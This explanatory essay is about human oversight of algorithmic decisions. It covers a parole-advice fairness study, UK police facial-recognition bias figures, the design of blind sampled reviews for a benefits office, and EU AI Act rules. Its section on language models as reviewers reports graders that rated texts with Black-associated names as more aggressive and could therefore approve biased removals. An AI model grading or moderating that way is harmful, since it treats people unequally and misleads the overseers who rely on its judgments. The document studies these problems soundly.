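If people follow biased advice because they don't notice the bias, showing it to them might help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who had no expertise in criminal justice. They decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data, altered so that every group had the same reoffending rate. Each participant made decisions alone, with a model's advice, and with both the advice and a chart, in varying order. The chart showed how far the model's positive predictive value (PPV) supposedly differed between ethnic groups, and which inputs contributed to the difference.

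Accuracy was about 60% in every condition. The share of participants' parole denials that were correct (their PPV) rose from 45% without help to 53% with advice and 63% with the chart. Differences in how each participant treated Black and white candidates, and men and women, also shrank. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions significantly fairer than unaided ones, and marginally fairer than those made with advice alone.

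A simpler explanation could be that participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition: 8 alone, 16 with advice, and 32 with advice and a chart. For each person, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates and ignored its direction, so chance gaps in opposite directions could not cancel out. A person who judges only four candidates of each race will often show a large gap by luck. The last column below shows the average gap expected from people with no racial bias who are right 60% of the time.

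| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap in accuracy by race | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With advice and a chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The measured gaps fall by about as much as they would if neither the advice nor the chart had any effect. This calculation is hard to reconcile with a simulation Daish and colleagues ran before the study, which found that the variability from the unequal numbers of decisions was not significant.

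The rise in PPV is doubtful for a related reason. Half the candidates in each condition reoffended, so anyone who is right more than half the time and denies parole to at least one person must have a PPV above 50%. The average PPV was 45% even though accuracy was 60%, probably because of how the study scored people who denied parole to few or no candidates, which is more likely in a set of eight.

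The advice and charts were also artificial. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random-number generator produced the bias figures, so the charts did not describe the advice beside them. Showing people a model's bias remains a plausible idea, and Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. A convincing test would give people the same number of decisions in each condition and use charts that describe a real model.

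### Police searches for a face

British police have long relied on human checks when they search for a suspect's face in the Police National Database. An officer submits an image, such as one from a security camera, and software made by Cognitec compares it with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. The government's *Summary* (2025) of an official test says police run about 25,000 such searches a month. A trained operator looks at the possible matches and passes any that seem right to an investigating officer, who reviews them again. Police are supposed to treat a match only as intelligence that needs further evidence.

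The test appears in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. When the person was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, where any match would be false. The software gives each match a similarity score, and the police can set a threshold below which it returns no match.

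| Threshold | True matches found | False matches: all searches | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The false-match columns show the share of searches for people in each group that returned at least one wrong person. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. A higher threshold removes the false matches but also loses some true ones, more of them for Black people. At 0.90, the software found 86.9% of true matches for Black people, 91.3% for white people and 97.9% for Asian people.

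A false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect. That person usually, but not always, belongs to the same group as the person in the submitted image. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women would be 9% of the top false matches despite making up about 1% of arrests, while White men would be 29% of the matches and make up 69% of arrests. The estimated shares of matches are only illustrative because the test database, unlike the real one, contained equal numbers from each group.

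Officers checking one search at a time could not have seen this pattern. The laboratory considered only the software, so it did not test whether officers' checks correct the pattern. The government's summary nevertheless says that policing is "confident" that its training and practices protect the public from the bias, but it gives no figures for how often officers reject a false match. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

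Even a very good check would not remove the inequality between groups. Suppose operators reject 95% of false matches in every group, and each search that produces a false match returns one wrong person. At a threshold of 0.80, about one search in 200 for a Black woman who is not in the database would still send a wrong name to an investigator, compared with one in 20,000 for a white woman. The check would prevent most of the harm, but the ratio between the groups would stay at about 100. The operators' task is also hard, because the software picks out the faces most likely to be mistaken for the right one.

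Wilding and Boffey, citing police documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a more direct remedy, a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month. The documents don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. A high threshold may lose many more true matches with blurred stills from security cameras than with the volunteers' photographs, which were generally good.

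The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use. According to the government's summary, the operational setting finds the true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

Outside scrutiny came late. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of it only in late November 2025, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay disappointing. By that month, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches, which is some reassurance, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. The Home Office has bought a replacement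 algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias, and it asked the police inspectorate to examine how officers use the searches.

In November 2026, the inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and that some did too little further checking before acting on one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays *Guardian* coverage. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users had also submitted blurred images or images with several faces. The safeguard the government had cited a year earlier therefore existed but was unreliable, though the reported findings don't establish how often it failed or whether it failed more often for some groups.

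### Judging without the advice

Almost all of this evidence concerns case-by-case oversight. It is much weaker evidence about reviewers who examine a random sample without seeing the score or the flag. Those reviewers may also have more time for each file because they read fewer.

The condition in which people decided alone is the closest to blind review, and its results differ between experiments. Wilson's participants chose about evenly between white candidates and others, while the European professionals favored women and Germans. Hiding the advice prevents automation bias, but reviewers still bring their own preferences. Choosing between applicants also differs from checking a finished decision against documents. An inspector comparing a claimant's stated rent with a bank statement has less room for preference than a recruiter guessing which of two applicants will work harder.

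## Designing a review that works with the metrics

Blind review of sampled cases avoids automation bias, but its results are only as good as the sample and the people who read it. The hypothetical benefits office could organize its review in this order:

1. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged claims from each group, and add targeted samples where metrics or complaints suggest a problem.
2. Hide the classifier's prediction from reviewers, and the claimant's group where possible.
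3. Have two people read each claim separately and a third settle their disagreements.
4. Test whether the reviewers treat the groups differently.
5. Record the kind and severity of every fault.
6. Recalculate the metrics with the corrected labels.
7. Name someone who can stop the system, and agree in advance when they must.

### Drawing the sample

Reviewers who choose their own cases often choose badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about checking borderline answers, or answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. It makes sense to check borderline answers, but reviewers can learn little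 about the rest from a sample of enjoyable ones, so a computer should draw the random sample.

The number of cases each group needs depends on the difference the office wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)².

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' error rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Distinguishing error rates of 20% and 10% takes 7.84 × 0.25/0.01 = 196, or about 200 cases per group. Distinguishing 20% and 15% takes about 900 per group.

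The office's classifier is wrong about 20% of group A's claims and 10% of group B's. Suppose the office had checked a sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims from each group instead of all 2,000.

| | All claims | Sampled | Classifier was wrong | Claims each one stands for | Estimated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 400 | 100 | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| Group A, unflagged | 600 | 100 | 17 | 6 | 102 |
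| Group B, flagged | 200 | 100 | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| Group B, unflagged | 800 | 100 | 6 | 8 | 48 |

The estimated error rates are 20.2% and 9.8%. Without the weights, they would be 42/200 = 21% and 31/200 = 15.5%, and the gap would appear about half as large. The same 400 claims give a gap in false positive rates (FPR) of 10.5 percentage points, with an interval from about 5 to 16. That is enough to show that the classifier exceeds the office's three-point limit, and it takes a fifth of the reading.

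Reviewers need larger samples to find rarer faults. If they read 300 random claims and don't find a particular fault, it could still affect about 1% of claims, because a sample of 300 would miss a fault that common about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. If the sample includes only 30 foster carers and reviewers don't find the fault in any of their claims, it could still affect about 10% of foster carers' claims.

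Targeted samples are better for finding such faults. The office could pull claims from foster carers and people with long surnames, claims just below the threshold, and claims that led to complaints. It should report these results separately, because if 12 of 40 claims behind complaints are faulty, that does not mean that 30% of all claims are. Complaints also come disproportionately from people who know how to complain, which is one reason to keep the random sample even when complaints provide plenty of cases.

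### Hiding the flag and the group

A claim's file may reveal its score even after the score is deleted from the screen. A flagged claim may contain a caseworker's notes, or bank statements that the office didn't request from other claimants. Reviewers will also find more errors in a file with more documents. The office should therefore remove the notes and gather the same evidence for every sampled claim, using records it already holds where possible.

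To test whether it has hidden the groups, the office can ask reviewers to guess each claimant's group. Half the sample comes from each group, so random guesses would be right about half the time. Over 400 guesses, they would rarely be right more than 55% of the time. If reviewers are right 70% of the time, something in the files reveals the group.

Reviewers who read cases blind can't explain why the system went wrong, because they can't see what it did. After they have recorded a verdict, the office can show them the flag, the score, the letters it sent and the length of any delay. They might then notice that the software cut off a surname, or that a letter was insulting. But they must not change their first verdict, because that would make the blinding pointless.

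### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 200 claims and mark those where they think the claimant made an error.

| | Second reviewer: error | Second reviewer: no error |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: error** | 25 | 15 |
| **First reviewer: no error** | 15 | 145 |

They agree on 170 claims, or 85%, which sounds good. But each marked only 20% of the claims, and two people who marked 20% at random would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

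kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. In the table, at least one reviewer found an error in 55 claims, but both found one in only 25 of those. With 200 claims, the interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.38 to 0.68.

No single threshold for kappa suits every purpose, partly because kappa depends on how often reviewers find errors. If each reviewer had found errors in half the claims, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The office should publish the table as well as kappa, and calculate both for each group. A much lower kappa in one group may mean that the written rule doesn't fit that group's circumstances.

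The adjudicator reads the 30 disputed claims with both reviewers' reasons but not their names. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can't reveal mistakes that both reviewers make. To look for these, the adjudicator should also read a random 20 of the 170 agreed claims. Overturning one would suggest eight or nine shared mistakes among the 170, although with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from one to about 40.

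Reading 400 claims twice, at half an hour per reading, would take 400 hours, compared with 300 hours to read all 600 flagged claims once. If the reviewers agree well early on, the second reviewer could read only a random quarter of the sample, which would reduce the total to 250 hours before adjudication.

### Measuring the reviewers' own gaps

A swap test works on people as well as on models. The office prepares 200 claims in two versions, differing only in names and other details that suggest a group. For each claim, one randomly chosen reviewer gets the group A version and another gets the group B version.

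Suppose the two reviewers reach the same verdict on 168 claims. On 24, only the reviewer with the group A version finds an error, and on 8, only the reviewer with the group B version does. If the names made no difference, these 32 disagreements should split about evenly. McNemar's test compares the two numbers:

z = (24 − 8)/√(24 + 8) = 2.8.

A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The reviewers find errors 8 percentage points more often when a claim seems to come from group A, with an interval from about 3 to 13 points. Their labels would make group A's base rate look too high and could hide some of the classifier's wrong flags. The office would have to hide names more thoroughly or change how it trains and recruits reviewers, then repeat the test.

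This measures the team, since one reviewer will rarely read enough altered claims to give a clear result. To check individuals, the office can slip in claims whose documents settle the answer. Even then, a reviewer who wrongly found errors in 12 of 100 correct claims from group A and 5 of 100 from group B would have a gap of 7 points, with a margin of error of almost 8. The office must remove altered claims from the sample before it calculates anything about the classifier.

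### Recording faults and acting on them

For each fault, reviewers should record what went wrong: a bad label, missing data, an unclear rule, a wrong prediction from correct data, or poor treatment after the flag. They also need a free-text field, because a fixed list can't include problems nobody has thought of yet.

The European Commission's method for assessing AI's effects on people's rights offers a model for recording severity. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method grades likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. The benefits office has good reason to do the same. Suppose reviewers find 20 faults in group A, all of them short delays, and 10 in group B, of which nine are short delays and one cost a family its home. Scoring the levels from 1 to 4 would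 give group A a total of 20 and group B a total of 13, so group B would seem better off. Reporting the number of faults at each level would show that group B had the only fault at the most severe level.

The office then recalculates the metrics with the corrected labels, weighting each sampled claim by the number of claims it represents. It should publish the results under the old and new labels, so readers can see how much the review changed them. If it trains the next classifier on the reviewed claims, it will need a fresh sample to test that classifier.

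Somebody also has to act on the results. Faas and colleagues draw on earlier work that sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can weaken), and the motivation to do the job well. A caseworker who can clear one claim but can't change the threshold doesn't have the power to fix a pattern across claims, and a director who never reads the review doesn't know enough to recognize it.

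The office might require its head of operations to pause the classifier whenever the whole confidence interval for either group's FPR lies above the 7% ceiling. In the sample of 400 claims, group A's FPR is 16.7%, with an interval from about 12% to 22%, so the classifier would have to stop. A gap above three points would require only a review of the options. A single fault at the highest level could also justify a pause until the office finds the cause. The plan should specify what will replace the classifier, because the old process may be no fairer.

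### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read far more cases than any team of human reviewers. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examined whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. The researchers replayed the opening messages of real chats with different names attached, then used a language model to judge whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. The study covered six chatbot models and 66 common tasks.

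Chatbot answers vary even when the name stays the same, so John will sometimes get the nursing advice by chance. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of these reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but in more than 2% when the oldest model wrote stories. People could hardly have done this work without a model. If a fault affects one pair in 1,000, someone would have to read about 3,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Using a model also meant that fewer people read private chats.

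To check the grades, the researchers had a diverse group of people rate some of the same material. The model's grades matched theirs closely for gender stereotypes and less closely for racial ones. When the model labeled features of the answers, such as simpler language, its labels were consistent with one another but sometimes indicated differences that people did not see. The raters saw only chats from public datasets, so the comparison does not show how well the grades would match on the private chats used for the main results.

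Subtracting reversed stereotypes also removes some of the grader's mistakes, because false alarms that are equally common in both directions cancel out. This does not help if the grader recognizes one kind of stereotype more easily than the other.

Models have improved greatly since 2024, but newer evidence is still mixed. In the 2026 study of bias in computer programs, researchers agreed with 82% of a language model's labels. That would be a kappa of 0.64 if the model and the researchers each found bias in half the cases, but only 0.44 if each found it in a fifth. Törnberg's 2026 tests are more worrying for anyone who wants to use a model as a grader. Nearly every model rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. A grader with that tendency could approve a moderation system that removes too many of those texts, because it would rate the removals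 as justified. Adding a second model would offer little protection, since it would probably share this bias.

An organization should therefore treat a grader as another classifier, with its own error rates in each group. A sample that people have also read can correct its results:

corrected rate = model's rate on everything + (people's rate − model's rate) on the sample.

Suppose the benefits office uses a model to label disrespectful letters among 10,000 sent to each group. The model labels 14% of group A's letters and 8% of group B's as disrespectful. People then read 200 of each group's letters, chosen at random, without seeing the model's labels. In group A's sample, the model marked 15% and people marked 11%, so the corrected rate for group A is 14% minus 4 points, or 10%. In group B's sample, the model marked 7% and people marked 8%, so the corrected rate for group B is 8% plus 1 point,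 or 9%. The correction reduces the gap between the groups from six points to one.

The correction removes the model's bias relative to the human readers, but the small sample limits its precision. If the model and the people disagree on 10% of the letters, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about six points, no better than the 400 human readings would give alone. If they disagree on only 4% of group A's letters and 1% of group B's, the margin falls to about three points. A model reduces the human effort needed to measure a gap only when it agrees very closely with people. A less accurate model can still find suspicious cases for people to read.

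### Standards, contested cases and responsibility

However good the graders become, people should still decide what counts as unacceptable unequal treatment, because the law often doesn't. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the EU's law gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable, and they doubt that technical standards will settle all such questions. A model could calculate the trade-offs of a three-point limit and draft arguments for and against it, but claimants can reasonably expect the choice to come from officials whom they can question and voters can replace.

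Contested cases raise the same issue on a smaller scale. If two inspectors disagree about whether money from relatives is income, a model may well explain both readings better than either inspector, but its answer wouldn't have the authority to change what claimants owe.

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives three reasons why human oversight might make decisions fairer: people might correct a system's errors, can answer for the outcome, and can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. The experiments on recruiters and other decision-makers weaken the first reason, at least for case-by-case oversight.

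The second reason is stronger. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't compensate a victim, and the threat of liability can't deter it. But a court can hold the benefits office responsible whether or not anyone read the claim. So this is a better argument for naming an official who answers for the system than for having a person approve every case. Blaming a junior reviewer who had five minutes and no power to change the classifier would not be real accountability.

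To illustrate empathy, Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of an undiagnosed disability or problems at home, and offers extra time. The student benefits because the teacher asked and could depart from the usual rule. A reviewer who reads a closed file months later cannot ask questions or make an exception, so a sampled review cannot replace an appeal in which the claimant can explain what happened to a person with the power to change the decision.

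### Bias testing and oversight under EU law

The EU's AI Act sets rules for both bias testing and human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but as of December 2026 these rules do not yet apply. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The official text on EUR-Lex gives the new dates:

| Systems | Articles 10 and 14 apply from |
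|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education, asylum and criminal justice | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

The original dates were August 2, 2026, for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2027, for the products in Annex I. They were delayed partly because technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The treatment of older systems leaves a large gap, because a private employer that starts using a hiring classifier in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may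 never have to meet these requirements.

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires a provider, the company or agency that develops a system, to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider's practices must also cover labeling and its assumptions about what the data measure. Under this requirement, a provider would have to defend using medical cost to stand for medical need. The article does not specify a fairness metric or set a limit on any gap.

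Testing for bias by ethnicity or health requires sensitive data that EU privacy law normally protects. The Digital Omnibus replaced the exception in Article 10 of the AI Act with a broader one, *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which already applies. Providers may use such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. The article also covers deployers (the organizations that use a system) and systems that are not high-risk, but it does not require them to test for bias.

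These conditions suit a one-time audit better than continuous monitoring. An office that deleted its records of ethnicity after fixing a gap could keep the totals, but it would have to collect that data again to check next year's claims. The ban on sharing may also force outside auditors to send code to officials and receive only totals, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

Article 14 covers oversight while a system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The people who oversee it must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police,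 border, migration or asylum work where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

The article requires "natural persons", so a language model can't be the overseer. But it does not require random samples, blinding or any measurement of how well overseers perform, and its general rules don't require a second reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier also criticize how it divides duties. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff and depends partly on how the deployer organizes their work. The deployer must choose competent people.

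Laux and Ruschemeier add that the awareness rule will be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias requires knowing what the right decision was, and often nobody does. A blind sample can supply some of that evidence. If caseworkers in the benefits office accepted 90% of the flags that blind reviewers later judged wrong, a regulator would have good reason to doubt that the caseworkers' oversight was effective.
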